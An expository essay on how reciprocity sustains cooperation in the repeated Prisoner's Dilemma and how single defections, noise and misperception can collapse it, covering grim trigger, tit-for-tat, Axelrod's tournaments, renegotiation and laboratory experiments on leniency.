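# How cooperation based on reciprocity can collapse after a single defection

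## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two ways cooperation can fail

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. To defect is to break a cooperative arrangement, openly or in secret, for one's own gain. Within a country, courts and police give people a reason to keep agreements even with strangers. No such authority exists between countries, so each side keeps an agreement because it expects the other to retaliate against a breach. Economists, political scientists and biologists have studied such agreements mostly through a simple game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theory of this game explains why the agreements can last and how a single defection can end them. It is also relevant to whether rival states or companies could keep an agreement to slow the development of advanced AI.

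Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that selfish individuals could not cooperate without a strong government over them. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) concluded that they can cooperate without any central authority if they have a large enough chance of meeting again.

### A single round

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The standard values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

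| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The row player therefore does better by defecting whatever the column player does. The same is true for the column player, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Axelrod's example is a pair of industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would be better off without the barriers, yet each does better by keeping its own whatever the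 other does.

Trusting the other player increases the incentive to defect here. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate scores 2 points more by defecting than by cooperating, whereas a player who expects the other to defect gains only 1 point by defecting.

Two conditions define the game. The payoffs must be in the order T > R > P > S, and 2R must exceed T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. With the standard numbers, 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. Axelrod points out that the two players' payoffs need not be equal, or even measurable in the same units. He also assumes that the players cannot make enforceable promises or change each other's payoffs, and that they know nothing about each other except how their own dealings have gone so far.

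### Repetition

The reasoning changes if the same two players expect to meet again, because a choice made now can affect what the other player does later. This influence of expected later rounds on present choices is usually called the shadow of the future. Its strength depends on the discount factor, δ (written w by Axelrod), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. The discount factor is less than 1 because people care less about a payoff the longer they must wait for it, and because there is always some chance that the relationship will end before the next round.

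We can use the discount factor δ to value a whole stream of payoffs. One point in every round is worth z = 1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + …. Multiplying z by δ gives the same series without its first term, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, one point per round forever is worth 10 points today, and three points per round are worth 30.

In a repeated game, a strategy specifies what a player will do after any possible history of play. A player who follows tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player who follows grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Grim trigger is far too harsh to recommend, but it is the natural place to begin because a player who is not deterred by the threat of permanent retaliation will hardly be deterred by a milder threat.

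### When grim trigger deters defection

Suppose that Ann is playing against Ben and that Ben follows grim trigger. If Ann always cooperates, she receives R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If she defects now, she receives T in this round. Ben then defects in every later round, and Ann's best answer to a player who always defects is to defect as well, so she receives P from the next round on:

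T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Ann has no reason to defect as long as the first amount is at least as large as the second:

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, and therefore:

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 to Ann and defection 14, so she cooperates. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so she defects. The future looks the same from every round, so if defecting in round one would not benefit her, waiting to defect in a later round would not either. Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, uses the same derivation with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and also gets a threshold of 1/2.

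Comparing Ann's gain from defecting with her later losses also shows why the answer is one half. If she defects, she gains T − R, or 2 points, once, and then loses R − P, also 2 points, in every later round. When δ is 1/2, the later rounds have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, the weight of the present round, so the gain and the losses cancel.

The threshold rises with the temptation T. It falls when mutual cooperation is worth more, and it also falls when mutual defection hurts more, since retaliation then takes more away from the defector. It doesn't depend on S, because a player who defects first against grim trigger, and keeps defecting, never receives S. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives students a variant in which the temptation is 10 and the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection stay at 3 and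 1. This raises the threshold from 1/2 to 7/9. If δ is 0.9 and those two payoffs stay the same, grim trigger works as long as T is no more than 21. In principle, it can sustain cooperation against any finite temptation if δ is close enough to 1, but players can seldom choose their δ.

The parties have some influence over δ. Axelrod notes that δ compares one round with the next, not one year with the next, so two parties who meet more often have a higher δ even if they have grown no more patient. He also recommends breaking a large exchange into many small ones. In an arms control treaty with many stages, each side has less to gain by cheating at any one stage and more still to lose. Henry Kissinger arranged the Israeli withdrawal from the Sinai after the 1973 war this way, tying each stage to Egyptian steps towards normal relations.

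A fall in δ can end cooperation that has lasted for years. According to an account that Axelrod quotes, when a manufacturer is about to go bankrupt, even its best customers begin to refuse payment and claim that the goods were late or faulty. The goods may be no worse than before, but the customers no longer expect to need the manufacturer next year.

The threat behind grim trigger is credible in the technical sense, even though Ben hurts himself by carrying it out, since he too receives 1 instead of 3. Slantchev checks what each player would want to do after a defection. If Ann will now defect forever, Ben can only lose by cooperating, because he would receive 0 in that round and change nothing afterwards. The same holds for Ann. Neither player gains by departing from the plan after any history of play, so game theorists call the equilibrium subgame perfect. Both would still prefer to go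 back to cooperating, but grim trigger gives them no way to do so.

Milder punishments allow cooperation to resume, but players must be more patient for them to deter defection. Slantchev considers players who answer a defection with a fixed number of rounds of defection and then cooperate again. With the standard payoffs, one round of punishment is never enough, because the defector gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in the next round, when points are worth less. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and the minimum δ falls towards the grim-trigger value of 1/2 as the punishment gets longer.

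Under tit-for-tat, unlike grim trigger, the defector decides how long the punishment lasts. Ann can restore cooperation with Ben at any time by cooperating for one round while he defects. She can therefore also exploit him by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns her T, S, T, S and so on. Axelrod shows that only this alternation and permanent defection need checking against tit-for-tat. Permanent defection yields the same payoffs as it does against grim trigger, so the threshold is the same. Alternation is unprofitable when T + δS ≤ R + δR, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here. Tit-for-tat therefore deters every kind of defection when δ is at least 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3, alternation is more profitable than cooperation, and below 1/2 permanent defection is too.

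### The known last round

All of this assumes that the players never know that they have reached the last round. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben know they will play exactly ten. In the tenth round, cooperating can't earn any later reward, so both defect. In the ninth, both can foresee defection in the tenth whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same argument applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. Slantchev proves a strong form of this result, that every Nash equilibrium of the finite game produces mutual defection in every round, however many rounds it has.

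Real players may not reason all the way back to the first round. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) observe in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that defecting in the last round is best regardless of what a player believes about the other. The earlier steps are less secure, because each requires a player to expect the other to defect later, and each step back depends more on what the players believe about each other's reasoning.

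An uncertain ending removes the known final round from which backward induction starts. If there is always some chance of another round, retaliation is possible after any defection. Axelrod (2000) notes that both players then have an incentive and an opportunity to build cooperation on reciprocity. The theory therefore includes the chance of the game ending in δ instead of fixing the number of rounds in advance.

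### What the folk theorem establishes

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat are two of the many ways to sustain cooperation. The folk theorem (strictly a family of theorems) is the general result about what repetition makes possible. A player's floor is the payoff they can secure even when the other player tries to hold it down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the floor is P, or 1 point per round, because a player who always defects cannot receive less. By the folk theorem, if some pattern of play can reach a pair of average payoffs, and these are above the floor for both players, then some equilibrium of the repeated game produces them, provided that δ is high enough. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham add in their course that the players must also observe one another's behaviour fast enough.

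An average of 3 points each satisfies these conditions, so full cooperation is possible, but so are many less attractive arrangements. For example, Ann might cooperate in every round while Ben alternates between cooperating and defecting. Ann would average 1.5 points and Ben 4. If she expected Ben to respond to any protest by defecting permanently, she would do better to accept this arrangement. The folk theorem provides no way to choose among these outcomes.

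Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. In *Discounted Repeated Games*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham ask their students to verify the general result that repeating an equilibrium of the single round forever is an equilibrium of the repeated game. If Ben will always defect, Ann gains nothing by cooperating, and the same is true for Ben if Ann will always defect. Two players who keep defecting for this reason are not reasoning badly. A high δ makes cooperation possible, but it does not ensure that players cooperate or restore cooperation once they expect defection from each other.

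Axelrod showed how cooperation can sometimes start among defectors. In a large population of players who always defect, with δ at 0.9, each scores 10 points against another defector. A lone newcomer who plays tit-for-tat scores only 9 against them. But two such newcomers score 30 each when they meet, so a small cluster of them outscores the majority if at least about 5 percent of its members' interactions are with each other. This argument works well for firms in a large market or animals in a large population. It is less useful for two rivals who deal only with each other, because neither has a cluster to join and one of them must be the first to risk cooperating.

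### Axelrod's tournaments

Equilibrium analysis also leaves open how well a strategy does against a mix of opponents. Axelrod proves that if δ is high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent, since one should defect against permanent defection but cooperate with grim trigger. To see which strategies do well in a mixed field, he invited game theorists to submit computer programs to a tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Fourteen people entered. Tit-for-tat, the simplest program in the field, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with the highest average score.

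Axelrod then circulated the results and held a second, larger round, with 62 entries from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists. This time the entrants did not know how long the games would be. Each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.997, far higher than any of the thresholds derived earlier. Rapoport entered tit-for-tat again and won again, although the other entrants knew it had won the first round and many had tried to improve on it. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in an individual game. It had the highest total because it sustained long runs of mutual cooperation with other programs, while more aggressive entries lowered one another's scores.

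Tit-for-tat's win in the second round was partly luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran code and ran the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, with special rules for breaking out of mutual defection, won about 31 percent. They also found that the field was unusually favorable to tit-for-tat. The programs cooperated in 75 percent of their moves on average, in part because many entrants had designed them with tit-for-tat in mind. The tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity can prosper among many kinds of opponent when the future matters, but they do not establish that tit-for-tat is the best form of reciprocity in general, and Axelrod did not claim that they did.

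The tournaments also had no noise, meaning errors in carrying out a move or in observing the other side's move. Axelrod lists both kinds of error among the things his basic model leaves out. The omission matters because tit-for-tat no longer won when Knight and colleagues reversed one move in a hundred at random.

### Feuds and decisive defections

When the grim-trigger condition holds and neither player makes a mistake, the players lose nothing by threatening retaliation, because they never have to carry it out. If one player does defect, by mistake or because it has misjudged the other, cooperation can end in two different ways, depending on how the defection affects the victim's ability to retaliate.

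A single defection often leaves the conditions for cooperation intact. The payoffs are unchanged, mutual cooperation is still possible in every round, and both sides still prefer it to mutual defection. But retaliation, which was meant to protect cooperation, now prevents it, because each side answers the other's last defection and so provokes the next. Family feuds follow this pattern. Axelrod mentions feuds in Albania and the Middle East that have gone on for decades, with each injury repaying an earlier one, until the original offence is lost in the past. Both families would be better off if the killing stopped, and either could stop its own part in it, but neither does because it expects the other to continue.

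Cooperation can also fail because retaliation comes too late or is too weak to matter, rather than because it prolongs the conflict. Suppose a supplier delivers the whole of a large order and agrees to wait for a single payment at the end, but the buyer keeps the goods and never pays. If no court will help, the supplier can retaliate only by refusing the next order, which is no loss to a buyer who never meant to place one. This is a decisive defection, meaning one after which the victim can no longer impose a loss that outweighs the defector's gain. A buyer who can see this in advance has no reason to fear retaliation.

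The derivation of the grim-trigger condition does not cover a case like the supplier's, because it assumes that Ben learns of Ann's defection before the next round and can then hold her to P for the rest of the game. Axelrod also explicitly assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or run away from the interaction. If a defection can remove the victim from the game or make the defector too strong to punish, the defector never receives the punishment payoffs on the right-hand side of the inequality, and a high δ no longer deters defection. Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, cites the political scientist Robert Jervis on the opposite case, the most favourable to cooperation, in which a state loses little when others cheat it but loses a lot over time if cooperation breaks down. Lipson thinks that such cases are more common in economic affairs.

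The two failures have different remedies. Forgiveness can end a feud, since both families gain if the retaliation stops. It would not help the supplier, who needed to arrange the exchange differently before it began. Axelrod notes that businesses filling large orders prefer to be paid in phases as they deliver, so that a buyer who stops paying can keep only one delivery without paying for it and loses the rest of the order.

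## How retaliation turns one defection into lasting conflict

A feud can begin without anyone intending to defect. A customs officer may stop a shipment on his own initiative, or an intelligence agency may mistake an exercise for a mobilisation, making a government that meant to cooperate appear to have broken its word. Even occasional errors like these can destroy cooperation between players who both want it. The harm one error does depends on how the players respond.

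### One mistake, round by round

Suppose Ann and Ben have cooperated for nine rounds and Ann defects by mistake in the tenth. The table shows their moves, Ann's first, with C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Round | Both use grim trigger | Both use tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | C, C | C, C |
| 10 (Ann's mistake) | D, C | D, C |
| 11 | D, D | C, D |
| 12 | D, D | D, C |
| 13 | D, D | C, D |

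Under grim trigger, cooperation is over by round 11. Ben defects because Ann did, and Ann defects because she knows he will. From then on, each receives 1 point per round instead of 3.

If Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat and Ann defects by mistake in round 10, Ben retaliates in round 11. Ann cooperates in that round because Ben cooperated in round 10, but in round 12 she retaliates while he goes back to cooperating. They continue to alternate, each scoring 5 in one round and 0 in the next, for an average of 2.5. Every defection after round 10 follows tit-for-tat correctly, so each player can honestly claim to be responding to the other.

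A second mistake may end the conflict or make it worse. If the player who was about to retaliate cooperates by accident, cooperation resumes. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both players keep defecting until one of them makes a third mistake.

### What a steady error rate does

If each player makes the wrong move 1 percent of the time, both move as intended with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801, so the chance of at least one error in any round is 0.0199. On average, the first error comes after about 50 rounds (1/0.0199), and two grim-trigger players then stop cooperating for good. Half of all such pairs will have collapsed by round 35, and only about 13 percent are still cooperating after 100 rounds.

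These figures matter little in a short relationship. If the game has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, about five pairs in six finish before anyone makes a mistake. Noise is most dangerous for players with a long future together, and that long future is also what makes grim trigger a powerful threat.

Two tit-for-tat players lose most of the benefit of cooperation in the long run, however rare the errors. Each player copies the other's last move, so Ann's move in round 1 determines Ben's in round 2, which determines Ann's in round 3, and so on. Ben's move in round 1 starts a second chain in the same way. Both chains start with cooperation, and in each round an error reverses a given chain with probability ε, turning cooperation into defection or defection into cooperation. The gap between a chain's probability of cooperation and its probability of defection starts at 1, and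 each round multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The gap therefore shrinks towards zero, and each chain ends up as likely to be at defection as at cooperation.

Errors in the two chains are independent, so late in the game Ann's and Ben's moves are like two separate coin tosses, and each of the four possible outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25. A lower error rate only delays this. At 1 percent, the chance of mutual cooperation falls to about 47 percent by round 50, and at 0.1 percent the same decline takes about ten times as long. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that the performance of tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

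### Why tit-for-tat's threat is weak

Ben could have prevented the feud by ignoring Ann's mistake. If he retaliates in round 11, he starts the alternation and receives T, S, T, S and so on. If he cooperates, Ann does too, and he receives R in every round. Ann compares the same two sequences when she considers alternating between defection and cooperation, and with the standard payoffs tit-for-tat deters her only if δ is at least 2/3. So whenever tit-for-tat deters Ann from alternating, Ben does at least as well by forgiving her as by retaliating. At δ = 0.9, retaliating is worth about 26 points to him and forgiving her is worth 30.

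Tit-for-tat also has a problem after mutual defection, because it requires both players to keep defecting, for 1 point each per round. A player who cooperated once would instead start the alternation and earn 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, which is better whenever δ is above 1/4. With the standard payoffs, then, there is no δ at which a player would want to follow tit-for-tat after every possible history. If T were 4 instead of 5, the only such value would be δ = 1/3. Game Theory 101's online lecture *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect* calls such a requirement an unrealistic knife-edge condition. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the exact conditions and concluded that this sensitivity to the discount factor appears to rule out tit-for-tat and similar strategies as reasonable solutions.

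Tit-for-tat still deters a player who is sure that the other will retaliate, but it is unclear whether a patient player should be sure of that. People may retaliate out of anger or to keep a reputation with third parties, but the model includes neither motive.

### The temptation to renegotiate

Grim trigger doesn't have this weakness, because a player who expects permanent defection can only lose by cooperating. But it depends on the players never talking to each other. After a defection, each player gets 1 point per round, although both could get 3 by agreeing to start again. If Ann can count on Ben to agree, the punishment doesn't deter her, because she can defect, collect 5 points, apologise and go back to receiving 3. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* observes that the punishments in repeated-game theory are often wasteful in this way, which makes their credibility doubtful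 when players can renegotiate freely.

Sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even when they can renegotiate, by using a punishment that benefits the punisher, who then has no wish to cancel it. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (van Damme, 1989) showed this, disproving the economist Joseph Farrell's 1983 conjecture that renegotiation would leave permanent defection as the only stable outcome.

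The simplest punishment of this kind lasts one round. After defecting, Ann must cooperate once while Ben defects, and then both cooperate again. Ben receives 5 points in the punishment round, so he has no reason to agree to skip it. Ann receives 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so she gains nothing by defecting if δ is at least 2/3. She could refuse the punishment and take 1 point instead of 0, but this would only delay it by a round, which doesn't benefit her if δ is at least 1/3. Cooperation therefore survives renegotiation whenever δ is at least 2/3.

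General results for other games have been harder to prove correctly. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) gave a counterexample to a step in a well-known 1989 proof by Farrell and Eric Maskin and had to make its conditions slightly stricter.

### Ways to end the alternation, and their costs

Most ways of recovering from errors also reduce what a player loses by defecting. In the student paper *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, Timmermans (2021) found that the strategies that did best under noise were generally the most forgiving, but were also easier to exploit. The next table compares tit-for-tat with five alternatives, assuming that both players use the same strategy. The last column gives the highest average payoff a player could get by repeatedly defecting against someone using the strategy, if δ is close to 1. Steady cooperation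 gives 3.

| Strategy | Moves from Ann's mistake on | Best average from repeated defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D,C; C,D; D,C; C,D … | 2.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | D,C; then C,D or C,C, at random | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | D,C; C,D; C,C | 2.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D,C; D,D; C,C | 3 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | D,C; C,C | 4 |
| Two rounds of punishment | D,C; D,D; D,D; C,C | 2.33 |

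A player using generous tit-for-tat cooperates after cooperation and forgives each defection with probability q. Ann gains 2 points by defecting once, but Ben retaliates with probability 1 − q, and she then loses 3 points in the next round. With δ close to 1, Ann has no incentive to defect as long as 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so Ben can set q as high as 1/3. At q = 1/3, a mistake leads to an average of two retaliations before somebody forgives. With a 1 percent error rate, the players average about 2.97 points per round, compared with 2.25 for tit-for-tat.

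The limit on generosity is lower for less patient players, because the condition becomes 2 ≤ 3δ(1 − q). The limit on q is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3. Molander concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs the damage from noise without exposing a player to exploitation. Below the limit, that holds here in the sense that the other player gains nothing by defecting. But against a partner who defects anyway, a player who forgives a third of the time averages 0.67 points per round instead of 1.

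Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reached a similar result in 1992 by simulating a population in which successful strategies spread. Grim (1996) recounts in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* that when players made random errors, the eventual winner was generous tit-for-tat rather than tit-for-tat itself. The winning strategy forgave about a third of defections.

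In contrite tit-for-tat, a player who defects by mistake accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn. This is the one-round punishment from the discussion of renegotiation, and it restores cooperation within two rounds. Deliberate defectors gain nothing from it, because the victim still retaliates every time. But the strategy corrects only the mistakes of the player who uses it. If Ann is contrite and Ben plays ordinary tit-for-tat, a mistaken defection by Ben still starts a feud, because he will respond to her retaliation with his own.

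Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and "win-stay, lose-shift" in games with noise, where players sometimes made moves they did not intend. They found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even better at restoring cooperation with players who had adapted. A generous player can compensate for a partner who is never contrite, but contrition works fully only if both players practise it.

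Contrition requires the players to agree on who made the mistake. Suppose Ann cooperates but Ben believes she defected. He retaliates, thinking he is justified. Ann sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. Neither sees a reason to be contrite, so they keep taking turns retaliating.

**Win-stay, lose-shift**, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after scoring 3 or 5 and changes it after scoring 0 or 1. After Ann's mistake, she has 5 points and defects again, while Ben has 0 and switches to defection. Both then score 1 and switch back to cooperation. But Ben also switches back when Ann is defecting on purpose. A permanent defector alternates between 5 and 1 points against him, an average of 3, and because the 5 comes first, defection beats cooperation at every δ below 1. Pal and colleagues obtained a noisy version of this strategy from one of their language models, and it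 was no longer an equilibrium when the game had a 1 percent chance of ending after each round. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were slightly below 5, patient players could use the strategy safely.

A player using **tit-for-two-tats** retaliates only after two defections in a row, and so overlooks every isolated mistake. If Ben plays this way, Ann can defect in every other round, scoring 5 and 3 in turn while he scores 0 and 3. Axelrod calculated that tit-for-two-tats would have won his first tournament. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th because some of the other programs exploited its tolerance.

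A punishment of fixed length also lets cooperation resume after a mistake. With a 1 percent error rate, players average about 2.9 points when punishment lasts two rounds and about 2.7 when it lasts ten. Longer punishments deter players who are less patient, but players lose more points each time a mistake triggers one.

Edward Green and Robert Porter applied this idea to cartels in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Cartel members agree to restrict output, but each sees only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand has fallen. In their model, whenever the price falls below a set trigger, the firms abandon the agreement for a fixed period, then return to it. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and the firms know that every price war follows a fall in demand. They must fight it anyway, because if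 they didn't respond to low prices, each would have reason to cheat. The plan works because the firms all see the same price and therefore know when the punishment starts and ends.

### Errors that only one side sees

Rival governments often lack any such common signal. Most Americans considered Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan consistent with the status quo, while China viewed it as a significant escalation. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) use this example in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* and work out what happens when one side misreads the other, which doesn't know it has been misread.

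The model is a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does and defects only if they expect the other to defect. But either player might be a hostile type who always defects. In each round, one player moves first and the other responds to what they think they saw. The roles then swap. The second player sometimes mistakes cooperation for defection but never the reverse. Players see the other's move only when the other goes first, and they care only about the current round. Players who aren't hostile therefore defect out of fear, not to deter future defections.

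To illustrate the model, suppose that mutual cooperation is worth 1, mutual defection 0, cooperating with a defector −1 and defecting on a cooperator 0.5. Players misread 5 percent of cooperative moves as defections. Ann and Ben are both friendly, but each starts with a 10 percent suspicion that the other is hostile. The first mover gains 1 if cooperation is returned and loses 1 if it isn't, so cooperating requires at least an even chance of a cooperative response. Allowing for misreadings, Ann or Ben will cooperate when moving first as long as their suspicion is below about 47 percent.

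In round 1, Ann cooperates, but Ben mistakenly sees a defection. He would always see a defection from a hostile player but only 5 percent of the time from a friendly one, so his estimate of the probability that Ann is hostile rises from 10 percent to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69 percent. He defects in response, and he defects again in round 2, when he moves first.

Ben's misreading does no lasting harm if Ann knows what he saw. She understands that even a friendly Ben would now defect, so his defection doesn't make her more suspicious, and she keeps cooperating when she moves first. Eventually he reads one of her moves correctly and learns that she is friendly, since hostile players never cooperate. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two friendly players who can see each other's misreadings are certain to cooperate eventually.

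If Ann doesn't know, she sees only that Ben appears to have defected in round 2. He may be hostile, he may have misread her in round 1, or she may be misreading him now. The chance of at least one of these two errors is 9.75 percent. Her suspicion rises to about 53 percent, which is above the limit, so she defects in round 3. Ben learns nothing from this, because by now he would expect a friendly Ann to defect too. The same is true in every later round, and they never cooperate again, even though both have drawn the correct conclusions from what they saw.

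More frequent errors could have preserved their cooperation. If players misread 10 percent of cooperative moves, Ann would find an innocent explanation for Ben's defection more plausible. Her suspicion would rise to only about 37 percent, below the new limit of 44 percent, and she would cooperate in round 3.

The permanent trap arises only if the error comes early. In this model, one correctly read act of cooperation permanently proves that a player is friendly, so two parties with a record of cooperation are safe from it. But governments change, and evidence about the last one may reveal little about the next. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study the extreme case in which each side is a succession of generations, and each generation knows only what the other side did most recently.

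This produces cycles of conflict and cooperation. A generation that inherits a conflict can't tell who began it, but it knows how many chances there have been for a mistake. After enough chances, the conflict is weak evidence that the other side is hostile, so the generation whose turn it is to move first tries cooperation. With a misreading rate of 5 percent and the other numbers unchanged, this happens every third round. At 1 percent it happens only every twelfth, because rarer mistakes take longer to become a believable explanation. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore lowers the share of rounds with any defection only from about 9.7 percent to 6.3 percent. As errors become rarer still, the share approaches about 5.7 percent rather than zero.

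Acemoglu and Wolitzky see this pattern in Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought repeated civil wars between 1851 and 1902. After four decades of more peaceful coexistence, fighting resumed in the 1940s. When the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán was murdered in 1948, crowds rioted in Bogotá, and the Conservatives saw the riots as a Liberal move against them. The civil war that followed led to a power-sharing agreement in 1957. Hard-line leaders negotiated it, so softer aims don't explain the peace. The history is consistent with the model, but it can't show that misperception mattered more than the parties' real conflict over power.

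The model also suggests that a mediator who only makes misreadings rarer will prevent some conflicts and prolong others. Mediators do much more good if they also reduce the initial suspicion, or let each side learn what the other thinks it saw. Leaders can help by choosing gestures that are hard to misread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's example is Nelson Mandela, who at the 1995 World Cup wore the jersey of South Africa's national rugby team, until then a symbol of apartheid.

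A side that is tempted to defect can take advantage of an opponent who excuses its mistakes. In another of the models that Acemoglu and Wolitzky review, a rival decides how much to claim, such as how much territory to occupy, and a defender receives a noisy signal of the claim. If both see the signal, patient players can keep the peace almost all the time with a tripwire, a threshold beyond which the defender always resists. The signal must rarely cross the threshold by chance, but cross it much more often if the rival takes a little more. If the defender let a crossing pass, the rival would stop taking the threshold seriously, so the defender has reason to resist even when the crossing was probably an accident. If only the defender sees the signal, nobody else knows when it has let a crossing pass. The defender is then tempted to dismiss every crossing as bad luck, and a rival who expects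 this will claim more. In that case, within a large class of strategies, the defender gains nothing from the relationship in any equilibrium.

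## What people and language models do after a partner defects

Whether one defection grows into a feud depends largely on what the victim does in the next round, which economists can observe in the laboratory. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas by computer in 2009 and 2010. After each round the game continued with probability δ = 7/8, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. After each game, players moved on to another anonymous partner and never met the same one twice.

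In the main treatments, the computer reversed one intended move in eight, and players knew this rate. They learned when the computer had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's, so the victim of a defection couldn't tell whether the partner had meant it. To cooperate, a player paid 2 points to give the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. Thirty points were worth one dollar, and the average participant earned $22.

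### Leniency when errors are possible

In the treatments with errors and a benefit of at least 4 points, players cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in similar games without errors. Some of the games without errors came from earlier experiments with other payoffs, but one was a control treatment with the same δ and a benefit of 8, so differences in design can't explain the whole gap.

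Fudenberg and colleagues call this behaviour leniency and distinguish it from forgiveness, which they define as returning to cooperation after a punishment has begun. Forgiveness was rarer than leniency. Once cooperation had broken down, players tried it again in 18 to 33 percent of the following rounds, compared with 6 to 28 percent in games without errors.

When 20 candidate strategies were fitted to the players' moves, the most common cooperative ones were tit-for-two-tats, a harsher version that punishes twice after two defections in a row, and forms of grim trigger that wait for two or three rounds with a defection. Relatively few people played ordinary tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. Many participants said afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to chance and defected themselves only after two or three.

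This reasoning is sensible when errors are so common. Suppose a partner means either to cooperate every time or to defect every time. The cooperator appears to defect one time in eight and the defector seven times in eight, so seeing a defection multiplies the odds that the partner is a defector by seven, and seeing cooperation divides them by seven. One defection after one cooperative move therefore leaves a player no more suspicious than at the start. A second defection in a row is much harder to excuse because it raises the odds to seven times their starting value.

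Lenient strategies also did well, although tit-for-two-tats had suffered from exploitation in Axelrod's second tournament. Some of the Harvard participants reported trying to exploit leniency by cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would blame the computer. In every treatment, a substantial number of players seemed to always defect, a strategy that did poorly wherever most partners were conditional cooperators.

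Moderate noise did little to reduce cooperation. With a benefit of 8, players cooperated 78 percent of the time without errors, 82 percent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 percent when it reversed one in eight. The first two figures fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's point that people excuse a defection more readily when they know mistakes are common, though the experiment did not test their model.

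Noise harmed cooperation more in the treatment with the smallest benefit, 3 points. Without errors, grim trigger would have sustained cooperation there at any δ above 2/3. When errors reversed one move in eight, permanent defection was the only equilibrium. It was also the most common strategy and earned the most. Players cooperated 32 percent of the time, compared with 49 to 61 percent in the other three treatments.

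Kindness doesn't seem to explain the leniency. The participants also divided money with a stranger who could not respond, and they answered a survey. The researchers concluded from both that concern for others was not a key factor when the payoffs strongly favoured cooperation. The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful repetition of the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016. Success meant a statistically significant effect in the original direction, so the exact percentages could still differ.

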